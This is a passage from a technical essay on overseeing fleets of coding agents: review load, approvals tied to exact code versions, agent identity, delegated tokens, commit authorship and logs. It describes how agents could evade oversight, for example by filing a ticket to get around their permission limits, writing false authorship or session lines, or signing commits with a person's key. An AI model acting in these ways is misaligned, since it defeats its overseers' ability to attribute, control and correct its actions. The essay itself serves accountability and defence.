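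A study of 718 ordinary companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a much smaller effect. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), companies that adopted coding agents wrote about 30% more code but didn't resolve significantly more tickets. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often, although the pull requests hadn't grown. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study and reports a 49% rise in review time. Some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also lead to more change requests. The study covers coding agents in general rather than orchestrators, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's figure, but a team measuring its own gains should count resolved tickets as well as merges.

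### Sixty hours of review

Suppose Amelia's team merges 20 pull requests a week and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them takes 10 hours, or two hours each for five reviewers. Reviewing 120 pull requests takes 60 hours, or 12 hours each. If reviewers send back a quarter of those changes and spend another 30 minutes on each corrected version, the total is 75 hours.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the same pressure on Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. Its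 open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours.

If Amelia's team still has only 10 hours a week for review, it can respond in several ways:

| Response | What happens to the 120 changes | What the team gives up |
| :- | :- | :- |
| More reviewers | All get a full review | 50 more hours a week from people who know the code |
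| Less time per change | Each gets five minutes | Any problem that takes longer than that to find |
| Sampling | A random 20 get a full review | Any check by a person on the other 100 |
| Review by risk | The 20 riskiest get a full review | Mistakes in changes that looked safe |
| Review by other models | A model reads all 120, and people read what it flags | A person who understands each change |
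| Fewer changes | The agents produce only what people can review | Most of the extra output |

Hiring may not help if only a few people are qualified to approve a change. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer could approve changes on their project, who looked at the junior's work about once a week.

As in monitoring, sampling can miss rare problems. If three of the 120 changes have a serious flaw, a random sample of 20 misses all three 58% of the time.

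Leadership in Tech's *We shouldn't be reviewing all this code* (2026) summarizes Rachel Laycock's case for moving feedback to before the code exists and keeping human review for high-stakes changes. Those changes can be hard to identify. Amelia's retry change is a few lines long and looks routine, but it can lose customers' records. It makes more sense to sort changes by what they could damage than by their length. Her team could fully review the 12 changes that touch customer data, permissions or Symphony's workflow file, then spend its last four hours on eight random changes from the other 108. If the random ones have serious problems, the team needs better criteria for judging risk.

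Anthropic describes teams that instead cap how much their agents do in a day so that people can keep up with review. In Symphony, the script that runs before each session could count the tickets in "Human Review" and block new work when there are more than 20.

With an orchestrator, the reviewer may be the first person to see the code. The programmer Simon Willison advises developers not to file pull requests with code they haven't reviewed themselves. When an agent opens the pull request from a ticket, no developer can follow that advice.

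### How agents' changes hold up

The risk of reading less code depends partly on how good the changes are. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a 46.41% rejection rate for agents' proposed fixes in one large dataset, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. But a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad, since someone else may already have fixed the problem.

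A merge isn't proof of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterward. It also cites research showing that people revised nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests before they were merged.

Two studies from September 2026 tracked code changes after they were merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for a later pull request that fixed a mistake in the original change. People checked a sample of the matches, and a model judged the rest. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts, which undo a change.

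| Author of the change | Fixed within 30 days | Reverted within 90 days |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% (of only 63 changes) | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3% | 11.5% |

The figure for people's fixes covers a slightly shorter period. The agents' combined rate in that period was 3.7%. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

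Codex ranks worst on fixes and best on reverts. The two measures may capture different problems, since a team can repair a small mistake without undoing the whole change. Kraishan's method may also count reverts of other changes, because it searches for revert messages among all later edits to the file that the change altered most. Teams also choose which agent gets which job, and an agent that gets easy jobs will look better. Both studies use changes from December 2024 to July 2025, and the agents have improved a great deal since.

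The number of changes matters more to an operator than these differences in rates. At 2.3%, Amelia's 20 changes a week would produce about one fix every two weeks. At 3.7%, 120 changes would produce more than four fixes a week. The extra volume multiplies the number of fixes by six, and the higher rate multiplies it by 1.6.

It's also hard to tell in advance which changes will need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared the features visible at the time of the merge and found almost no difference between the changes that later needed fixing and the rest. The exception was the number of commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so it's reasonable to look more closely at changes with many commits.

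Making changes easier to undo can make up for some of the missing review. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company adapted its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back.

### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that past a certain volume, nobody can really be responsible for what a team merges. In their account, responsibility for a decision requires both authority (the formal right to make it) and capacity (enough time, attention and access to work out what the change does and how it could fail). A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has gone through without anyone having both.

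They call the number of decisions that need approval in a given time *G*, and the number that a person can properly check *H*. On Amelia's team, *G* is 120 a week and *H* is 20.

Romanchuk and Bondar first claim that orchestrators guarantee a process, not a result. Their example is an orchestrator that treats a job as complete when the agent has written "COMPLETE", no tasks are open and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. None of these conditions requires running the code. Symphony fits this description because it ends a session when the agent moves the ticket. Other designs don't, because a script can start agents that check the work and a merge queue can run the tests itself. Romanchuk and Bondar would answer that such checks still don't help a person understand the change.

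Next, they claim that *G* can grow past any fixed *H*, because an operator can always add agents while people read no faster. The numbers from OpenAI and DataFusion fit this. But DataFusion can't control how many strangers send it code, whereas an operator chooses whether to let *G* outgrow *H* by deciding how many agents to run.

They also assume that every change needs one person's approval, that nobody is responsible for the changes taken together, and that the organization values speed over careful checking. These assumptions fit many companies, but open-source projects may have no approval to examine. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

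Romanchuk and Bondar's weakest claim is that understanding collapses at some threshold instead of declining gradually. They offer no measurements and say their argument depends only on the threshold existing, not on its value. But a reviewer with six times as much work as they can handle could still read every sixth change properly, and in Anthropic's experiment, people approving single commands became less careful gradually. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a growing share of approvals come from people who don't know what they are approving.

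That is still a serious problem, especially for an auditor, because the record of an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code. An auditor can roughly tell by comparing the size of each change with how quickly the reviewer approved it, since nobody can read 2,000 lines in 90 seconds.

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that an organization has three choices: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for a whole group of changes, or let the system merge on its own and accept liability for the results. The second seems the most practical for routine work. For example, Amelia could be responsible for everything the agents do to the import program in a given week. She wouldn't read every change, but she would watch the number of skipped records and could stop the agents if it rose. This only works if she has the time and access to do it.

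### What tests and videos can show

One reply to Romanchuk and Bondar is that reviewers don't have to read everything if a change comes with good evidence. To review 120 changes in 10 hours, Amelia's team would need evidence that cuts the average review from 30 minutes to five.

Automated tests do part of this, but only for behavior someone thought to test. A test that counts retries passes whether the program then skips the record or abandons the import, so Amelia can't use it to check that the program does the one she wanted.

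Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that more tests make the problem worse, because a busy reviewer will rely on a passing test result that takes a second to check instead of spending half an hour on the code. They cite older research on automation but none on code review. Even if they are right, more tests may improve the code while the reviewer understands less of it. A team could reasonably accept that for low-risk changes, but it shouldn't treat the reviewer's approval as an extra safeguard.

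The videos that Symphony's agents attach let OpenAI's product managers and designers judge a feature without running the code. A video of the download button in ticket ABC-123 shows most of what Amelia would ask about, but a video of the retry change is nearly useless because there is nothing to see until records go missing. The agent also chooses what to record, so the video shows a case that worked.

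As with comments on a ticket, evidence is more useful when it comes from somewhere other than the agent. Romanchuk and Bondar warn against systems that search an agent's report for text such as "tests: pass" and treat that text as a test result.

### Approving one exact version

An approval can also go out of date. Suppose Amelia approves a change at noon and an agent adds another commit at one o'clock to resolve a conflict. If the approval still counts, the team merges code that nobody approved.

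Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how MewDesign, a company with an AI design product, prevents this. Each approval is a record that names the person, the action, the target and the exact version of the code. It is valid only if all of these are true:

- The person is on the list of approvers.
- The target is the one named in the approval.
- The code is still at the version the person approved.
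- The action is within what the person allowed.
- The approval hasn't expired, and nobody has used it already.

Each evidence record contains a claim, the version it applies to, what checked it and the result. Work can move forward only when every required claim has a passing result for the current version. The claims are deliberately narrow. A MewDesign server once accepted a request to install new code before the running program had changed, so the system now also checks which version is running and whether it works.

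In July 2026, Pang and colleagues examined 50 of these records across 26 issues and pull requests. Five pull requests reached a request for approval of an exact version. Three of them went on to the test environment, and two stopped before the merge.

In one of the three, a person replied to the agents' plan at 05:59 with the approval phrase and some extra text. The system didn't accept the reply, and work started only after an exact reply at 08:03. By 14:16 the change was running in the test environment. At 14:59 a review led to a new version, which cancelled the earlier approval and evidence. An hour later, the reviewing agent found that the test results were still for an older state of the code, and it stopped instead of reusing them.

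This is one incident at one company, and the system's main designer carried out the audit. Pang and colleagues didn't compare the method with another or try to break it. They also say agents could still get around some rules, because those rules exist only as written instructions.

Even when the method works, it addresses only part of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument. It proves which version Amelia approved, but not that she understood it. It also gives her more work, since every new commit needs a new approval. It's still worth having, and a team can easily get some of the benefit by setting its code host to cancel approvals whenever the code changes.

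MewDesign's agents post through a person's account. If that account is on the list of approvers, the system may be unable to distinguish an agent's approval from the person's.

### Models as reviewers

A model can read all 120 changes, and one already reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Tibo Sottiaux, who leads the organization responsible for Codex, said on The Pragmatic Engineer podcast in September 2026 that an automated security scan is mandatory for all of OpenAI's pull requests. The scan blocks the merge if it finds a problem, according to 龙玥's *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese report on the interview. A mandatory scan checks every change, but it can still miss flaws.

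OpenAI's reviewing model comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. Many of the comments are therefore useful, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the model misses.

OpenAI deliberately accepts some misses, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth the reader's time, which they express as

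*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another ten, and the model estimates a 10% chance that the bug is real. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment's expected value is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, and the model should leave it out. If the bug would take 100 hours to fix, the expected value is almost ten hours. A team should therefore instruct the model to make more comments, including doubtful ones, on code that could do serious damage.

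Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. This is more likely when serious problems are rare. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports critical issues in fewer than 0.1% of scanned commits, so a team could see months of clean results without learning whether the scanner would catch the next real problem. However, OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that need a bug fix later, which suggests that the reviews prevent some mistakes.

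Models are less suited to judging whether the team wanted the change. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has. Sottiaux expects models to take over checking correctness and security, while people discuss what a change is for and whether it's worth making. They can discuss this before the agent starts. For example, Amelia could take a minute to decide what happens to failed records when she approves the ticket, instead of looking for the agent's decision in the finished code.

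### When the same model writes and reviews

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. How much this helps depends on whether the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of bugs independently, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same bugs, 20% do.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs and found that it caught fewer of them in Codex's code than in people's code. The reviewer may overlook the same kinds of bugs as the author, or Codex may have already removed the easy ones. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Its known bugs came from an earlier reviewing model's comments that people had confirmed, so it left out any bug that both models overlook.

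mabl's *When the Codex review catches blocking issues the Claude review missed* (2026) describes a team that reviews all its code with Claude and sometimes adds a review by Codex. Codex regularly found serious problems that Claude had missed. The team doesn't know whether Codex is a better reviewer or whether any second review would have found more. Conor Bronsdon, who hosts a podcast about AI, told The Enterprise AI Show's *Stop Reading the Diffs* that models from different companies catch more bugs together because they have different blind spots. That is plausible, but it's his experience rather than a measurement.

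Having a different model review the code doesn't help if both agents start from the same mistake. Pang and colleagues point out that a reviewer that shares the author's assumptions and context may repeat the author's conclusion. In the date library job, a ticket that doesn't mention time zones could mislead both Claude and Codex. The reviewer should get the original request and the code, run the tests itself, and see the author's explanation only afterward, if at all.

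A team can test this on its own code by giving three reviewers the same 50 old changes that later needed a fix: the model that wrote the change, in its original session; the same model in a new session; and another company's model in a new session. If the same model finds many more of the bugs in a new session, the shared context was the problem. If only the other company's model does, it's worth paying for both models.

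## Giving each agent its own identity

MewDesign's agents post through a person's account, so an agent's approval can look like that person's. Symphony's agents can cause the same confusion on the task board. Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe an optional Linear tool, linear_graphql, that keeps Symphony's credential away from the agents, but Linear receives that same credential whichever agent wrote the request. *symphony-tracker 0.1.0*, part of a Rust version of Symphony, copies this design.

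The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises against sharing credentials in any context. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that sharing them leaves gaps in accountability, whether people or agents do it. It also says that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

### Two agents edit ABC-125

Suppose ticket ABC-125 asks for a way to delete old import reports. It is in "Backlog" because nobody has decided how long to keep the reports. One agent is building the download button for ABC-123, and another is speeding up the report page for ABC-124. At 10:02 one of them changes the description of ABC-125 to "delete reports older than 30 days". At 10:04 one of them moves the ticket to "Todo", and within 30 seconds Symphony starts a third agent on it.

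Linear's history shows two changes from one account. Both agents were running at the time and each had a reason to look at old reports, so it's impossible to tell from the history whether one agent made both changes or each made one.

The history may not even show that an agent was involved. According to Linear's *OAuth actor authorization*, changes normally appear under the name of the user who authenticated. If the agent uses a key that Amelia created, the history names Amelia as the person who chose 30 days and released the ticket.

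The two agents' transcripts would probably contain the answer. Symphony could also record it, since every request passes through Symphony and can be matched there to the session that sent it. The specification requires a session ID in the logs of a session's start and end, but it doesn't require a log entry for each request to Linear.

### What Linear's agent accounts change

Linear also lets an operator install an agent as an app with its own account. According to Linear's *Getting Started*, an administrator has to approve the installation and can later restrict the app to certain teams or revoke its access. The app can't request administrator rights. When someone assigns a ticket to it, Linear records the app as the "delegate" and leaves a person as the assignee. People can filter the board by delegate to see which tickets agents are handling.

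With such an account, the history of ABC-125 would show that Symphony, not Amelia, made the changes. It still wouldn't show which of Symphony's agents made them, because the agents all share the app.

An operator could install ten apps, "Symphony 1" to "Symphony 10", and have each running agent use a different one. A ticket's history might then show that Symphony 4 changed the description and Symphony 7 moved the ticket. The operator would have to add this feature to Symphony and record which session used which app, since different agents would use the same app over the course of a day.

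Display names would not reliably show which agent made a change, though they seem easier to use. An app can supply any name when it creates a ticket or comment, and Linear then shows something like "Mark (via Symphony)". Linear describes this only for new tickets and comments, so neither change to ABC-125 would have a name attached. Agents that use linear_graphql also write the request themselves, so an agent could enter the wrong name, such as "Amelia" instead of "Mark".

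Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction* describes a more useful record, the agent session. It shows the status of one agent's run, the agent's progress reports, and links to the pull request and the session in the agent's own software. An agent can't add entries of the type reserved for users' messages, so it can't invent an instruction from Amelia there. Linear creates these records when someone mentions an agent or delegates a ticket to it. Symphony finds its tickets by polling the board, so the operator would have to make Symphony create the records. Even then, the record for ABC-123 is attached to that ticket, and someone investigating ABC-125 would have to know to look there.

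The easiest fix is to change Symphony's tool. The tool could log the session ID with every request, reject requests that set a display name, and post its own comment on any ticket that an agent changes, such as "The session working on ABC-123 moved this ticket to Todo." Because the tool would write that comment, the agent couldn't get it wrong.

### Four meanings of identity

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a discussion in November at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She notes that people haven't always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running copy of it. Coding agents have at least four identities that people confuse:

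| Identity | Example | Question it answers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The model | GPT-6.1 Sol | Which model produced the output? |
| The configured role | The import team's Symphony agent, with a particular version of WORKFLOW.md | What did the operator set the agent up to do? |
| The session | The run on ABC-123 that began at 9:00:30 | Which agent took the action? |
| The person | Amelia | On whose authority did the agent act? |

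The model's name helps if the vendor announces a fault in that model, but it can't distinguish fifty agents that use it, and neither can a role they share. If the agents started making bad changes on Tuesday, though, it's useful to know that someone edited WORKFLOW.md on Monday.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on its task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent. An operator who separates the four meanings can have both a lasting identity and a short-lived one, because the role can last for months while the session lasts an hour.

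A restart should create a new session identity and keep the agent's role. When the agent on ABC-123 stalled at 9:50, Symphony replaced it with one that couldn't see the first agent's conversation. If both used the same session ID, an overseer might blame the second agent for the first one's edits. The new session's record should also name the session it replaced. Symphony should revoke the old session's credential, in case a command from that session is still running.

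A subagent needs its own session ID and a link to the agent that started it. OpenAI's naming scheme shows that link in names such as "/root/reviewer/tester". The person responsible for the work stays the same when an agent restarts or delegates, unless someone else takes over.

In Symphony, counting thread IDs shows how many agents worked on a ticket. A thread is one conversation with Codex, and it stays the same for an agent's whole run. Symphony's "session ID" combines the thread ID with the ID of a turn, so it changes every turn, and someone who counts session IDs could mistake one agent's 20-turn run for the work of 20 agents.

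### An account for each agent

The oldest way to give a program an identity is a service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. If each agent has its own account, any service that records who made a change shows which agent made it, and an administrator can disable one agent's account without stopping the others.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an imaginary company that, in a hurry, gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's rules and bank details that the agent changed during a data "fix". The account has no named sponsor (a person responsible for the agent), and nobody has defined how much the agent can do unattended. A new account with the same permissions would have let the agent make the same orders, although the auditors would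 have identified the agent sooner.

Accounts work well for agents that exist for months, such as a permanent reviewer. They work less well for Symphony's sessions, because an account made for a one-hour session has to be deleted afterward, and an abandoned account with a working password is a security risk.

### Credentials that expire with the session

For short sessions, the operator can keep one account for the role and issue a separate credential to each session:

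1. The orchestrator registers the new session, with its ticket, role and responsible person.
2. An issuing service checks that the request really comes from that session. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs identities that other programs can verify, as one way to do this. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks facts about the running program instead of trusting a name that the program supplies.
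3. The service issues a credential that works for, say, 15 minutes and only with the services the ticket needs.
4. The harness attaches the credential to the agent's requests, so it doesn't appear in the model's context.
5. The harness renews the credential while the session runs. When the session ends, the renewals stop and the last credential soon expires.

A short expiry time limits the damage from a stolen credential. The key that contractors obtained for some of Anthropic's models worked for about two weeks. If it had expired after 15 minutes, they would have had to keep obtaining new ones to retain access.

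Most such credentials are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends tokens bound to their rightful holder, for example with the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard. The harness keeps a secret key and uses it to sign a short proof for each request. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key. The agent shouldn't be able to read the key, because it could then leak both the token and the key.

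The Coalition for Secure AI also proposes binding the identity to verifiable facts, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, and rechecking the identity at every critical operation. An operator can do this for the harness, but it's harder for a model that runs on a vendor's computers, because the operator usually has to trust the vendor about which version responded.

Many services don't support credentials that expire this quickly. For example, Chat SDK, a toolkit for building bots, obtains Linear tokens that last 30 days. An operator can work around this with a gateway, a program that holds the 30-day token, accepts short-lived credentials from agents, and decides which requests to pass on. Symphony's Linear tool already does most of what a gateway does, but it passes on every request.

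### Tokens that name the person and the agent

If an agent uses Amelia's own token, services can't distinguish it from her. Security engineers call this impersonation. Under delegation, the token names both of them, so the service can record that the agent acted on Amelia's authority.

OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has an extension for this called Token Exchange. The agent's software sends an authorization server two tokens, one that represents Amelia and one that represents the agent. If the server's policy allows the combination, it returns a new token with Amelia as the subject and the agent as the actor. If that agent starts a subagent, the software repeats the exchange. The token for a subagent that writes tests for ABC-123 might contain:

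- **Subject:** Amelia
- **Current actor:** the test-writing subagent
- **Earlier actor:** the main agent on ABC-123
- **Permissions:** read the code, and push to the branch for ABC-123
- **Expires:** 10:15

The line from Amelia through the main agent to the subagent is the delegation chain. Under the Token Exchange standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider the subject and the current actor, but not the earlier actors, who are listed only for information. The chain is useful to an investigator, but a service that follows the standard won't refuse a request because an untrusted agent appears earlier in it. The authorization server has to decide whether to refuse for that reason when it issues the token.

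With Symphony, it isn't obvious who the subject should be. The orchestrator's record of a ticket doesn't include its author, who may be an agent anyway. The best candidate is the person who moved the ticket into an active status, because that move starts the work. The operator would have to look up that person in Linear's history, which is reliable only if the agents don't use a person's key. Operators should therefore remove the shared credential first.

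### Permissions that can only shrink

In a safe delegation chain, no agent can pass on a permission it doesn't have. If *P*₀ is everything Amelia may do, and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the permissions that each link agrees to pass on, the last agent may do only

*P*ₙ = *P*₀ ∩ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means "what both sets contain", so each link can keep the set the same or shrink it.

Suppose Amelia may edit any ticket in the import project, change its code and install new versions for customers. She lets the main agent edit ABC-123, file new tickets in "Backlog" and push code to one branch. The main agent lets its subagent read the code and push to that branch. The gateway blocks the subagent from editing ABC-123. If the main agent tries to give the subagent permission to install a new version, the authorization server rejects the request because the main agent never had that permission.

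Under these rules, neither agent in the earlier example could have touched ABC-125, so there would have been nothing to investigate. The agent permissions that Linear describes cover teams and kinds of data, so the operator's gateway would have to restrict each agent to one ticket.

Token Exchange doesn't guarantee that a subagent's permissions stay within its parent's. That depends on the authorization server's policy, which an operator should test by having a subagent request something its parent can't do. A subagent's token should also expire no later than its parent's, or the subagent could keep working after its parent's authority has run out.

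An agent can use the board to get around the whole chain. Suppose the agent on ABC-124 isn't allowed to change the database. It files a ticket asking for the change and sets it to "Todo". Symphony then starts a new agent on that ticket with the normal permissions for the role. If those include changing the database, the first agent can get the change made without either agent exceeding its permissions. The gateway can prevent this by letting agents file tickets only in "Backlog" and letting only people move tickets out of it.

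### Where the standards stand

NIST has not yet published a guide to agent identity. It released a concept paper in February 2026 and accepted comments on it until April 2. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and is still open for comments. The draft project description is not out yet.

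NIST has made more progress on the underlying parts. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The planned project would cover agents inside organizations, with software development as one of three possible use cases. For now, it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

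At the IETF, the OAuth working group discussed agent identity, as did WIMSE, which deals with the identity of programs that work across several systems. A separate session called AUDIT covered how to trace delegation between agents. One draft proposes a model called AIMS. According to NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity*, systems that follow it must preserve information about who authorized a delegation, what the agent may do under it and when that authority ends.

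The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper in October 2025 arguing that agents should act on authority delegated by users instead of impersonating them. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between the fine-grained answers people and agents expect from identity systems and what organizations have put in place.

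An operator can build most of the design with what exists today:

| Need | Means | State |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Prove which program is running | SPIFFE | In use |
| Name the person and the agent in one token | OAuth Token Exchange | Finished standard |
| Make a stolen token useless | DPoP | Finished standard |
| Carry a person's authority through a series of services and agents | Transaction Tokens | IETF draft |
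| Identify programs across several systems | WIMSE | IETF drafts |

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provides some of this. A company creates a blueprint for each kind of agent, then creates individual identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the individual identities, which have no passwords of their own. Each identity has a human sponsor. A team running Symphony could use one blueprint for its role, but would still have to either create an identity for every session or record the session IDs separately.

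Nvidia has entered the same market. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the company's platform combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring. The shared Linear credential still needs fixing with either product, because Linear can record only the identity it receives.

### Who wrote the code

Git records who did what, separately from any account. Each commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. If an agent writes a change and Amelia later moves it to another branch, the agent can remain the author while Amelia becomes the committer.

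Both names are plain text from Git's settings. An agent on Amelia's laptop normally uses her settings, so its commits carry her name. The agent can also change the settings with one command. Co-author lines, which many coding agents add at the end of the commit message, are plain text too.

A signed commit is stronger evidence. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the commit's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes the author's name or a line of code afterward, the check fails. But the signature proves only that something with access to the key signed the commit. If the agent can use Amelia's key, it can sign as Amelia, and the false record looks more trustworthy than an unsigned one.

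A commit message can also link to the session that produced it, so a reviewer can read why the agent made the change. A link that the agent types may point to the wrong session. The orchestrator can add the link more reliably because it started the session and has the session's ID.

Commits are often too coarse to show who wrote which lines, since an agent may have written 40 lines of a file and a person the other 10. Agent Trace, an open format that the company behind the Cursor editor published in early 2026, records authorship by ranges of lines. It can mark each range as written by a person, AI, both or an unknown author, and include the model's name and a link to the conversation. The record's accuracy depends on the coding tool that writes it, and an agent can change the record if it can edit the file where the tool stores it.

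The Linux kernel project asks contributors who use an AI tool to add an "Assisted-by" line with the tool's name and the model version. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that person takes responsibility for the change. The rule sensibly separates help from responsibility, but it relies on honesty, because an agent could write either line.

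| Mark | Could an agent simply write it wrongly? |
| :- | :- |
| Author and committer | Yes |
| Co-author, "Assisted-by" and "Signed-off-by" lines | Yes |
| Link to the session | Yes, unless the orchestrator adds it |
| Agent Trace record | Yes, if the agent can edit the stored record |
| Signature | Only with access to someone else's key |
| The code host's record of which account uploaded the commit | Only with access to someone else's credential |

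To make authorship records reliable, an operator can keep the signing keys out of the agents' workspaces and run a small signing service. The service would check which session sent the request, confirm that the commit's author field and session link match that session, and then sign the commit. The code host would reject commits without a valid signature. Many teams combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which creates a new commit without the original signatures. Those teams should keep the original commits or copy the session links into the new commit's message.

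### Cost, privacy and names that nobody checks

Fifty agents that each run ten sessions a day need 500 session identities daily. At five minutes each, registering them by hand would take almost 42 hours a day, so only automatic registration is practical. Linear doesn't charge for agents' accounts, but other services may charge for every account. A small team can avoid most of the cost with one account for the role and a gateway that records the session. The team should create separate accounts only for the few agents whose permissions differ.

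Privacy is a harder problem. Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent could also let services link a person's activities. An agent looking for a flight might reveal that its user has a medical condition and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. She points out that a service can often check that an agent is authorized to act without learning who authorized it. An operator can therefore give each outside service a different, meaningless identifier for Amelia and keep the list that connects them, which an auditor could still request during an investigation.

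Inside a company, someone has to be able to look up Amelia's name, or nobody can be held responsible for what her agents do. The same records show when she works and how often her agents fail, and a manager could use them to rank her. The operator should decide who can look up names, and for what purpose, before creating the records.

The most serious objection is that names can create false confidence. A company could register 500 agents, give them all the same broad permissions and never look at the register again. Flanagan notes that knowing which software made a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it. Similarly, Amelia's name in a token shows that she or her credential started the chain, but not that she understood what the agent would do.

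Services should use an agent's identity to decide which requests to refuse, and operators should test that they do. An operator could have the agent on ABC-123 try to edit ABC-125, post a comment under Amelia's name and push a commit with another agent's session link, all of which should fail. The operator could then revoke one session's credential and check that that session's agent loses access while the other forty-nine keep working.

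## Recording what the agents do

A session ID helps an investigator only if some record connects it to what the session did. Some of these records are much better evidence than others, though people tend to call them all "logs".

### Five kinds of record

| Record | What it contains | What an overseer can establish | What stays open |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Status view | The agents running now | Which agents need attention | Anything about last week |
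| Operating log | Short entries about the orchestrator's actions | When a session started, stalled or ended | What the agent did in between |
| Transcript | One session's inputs, tool calls and results | Which commands the agent requested and what came back | Whether anyone has edited the file |
| Trace | Linked, timed records from several agents | Which agent started which, and in what order they acted | Often the content of each action |
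| Audit record | Any of the above, complete and protected | That nobody has changed the record since | Whether the entries were accurate to begin with |

The dashboard would have shown a finished card for the agent that made Amelia's import program skip records. The operating log would have recorded the end of its session, and the transcript would have contained the edit. That would be enough for Amelia, but the customer who lost 200 records has less reason to trust files that Amelia's team could have edited, and might want an audit record.

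Even a complete transcript can leave out what an action did. It records what the model saw, so if an agent runs a script that deletes 200 files and prints "done", the transcript contains only the command and the word "done". An investigator would need the script or a backup to find out which files are missing.

### What Symphony has to log

Kotliarskyi and colleagues' specification sets a low minimum for logging. Every log entry about a ticket must include both Linear's internal ID and the readable identifier, such as ABC-123. Entries about the start and end of a session must also include the session ID, which combines Codex's thread and turn IDs. Entries use a "key=value" format and give an outcome, such as "completed" or "retrying", with a short reason for any failure.

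Symphony's specification doesn't prescribe where logs go, and it discourages logging large raw payloads. If one log destination fails, Symphony should keep running where possible and send a warning through another. A team with only one destination might therefore never get the warning.

The log for the ABC-123 run described earlier might look like this. The example includes times, which most logging software adds, although the version printed with OpenAI's announcement doesn't list them among the required fields.

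```
09:00:31 issue_id=7f2c issue_identifier=ABC-123 session_id=T1-1 outcome=started
09:40:00 issue_id=7f2c issue_identifier=ABC-123 session_id=T1-1 outcome=completed
09:40:01 issue_id=7f2c issue_identifier=ABC-123 session_id=T1-2 outcome=started
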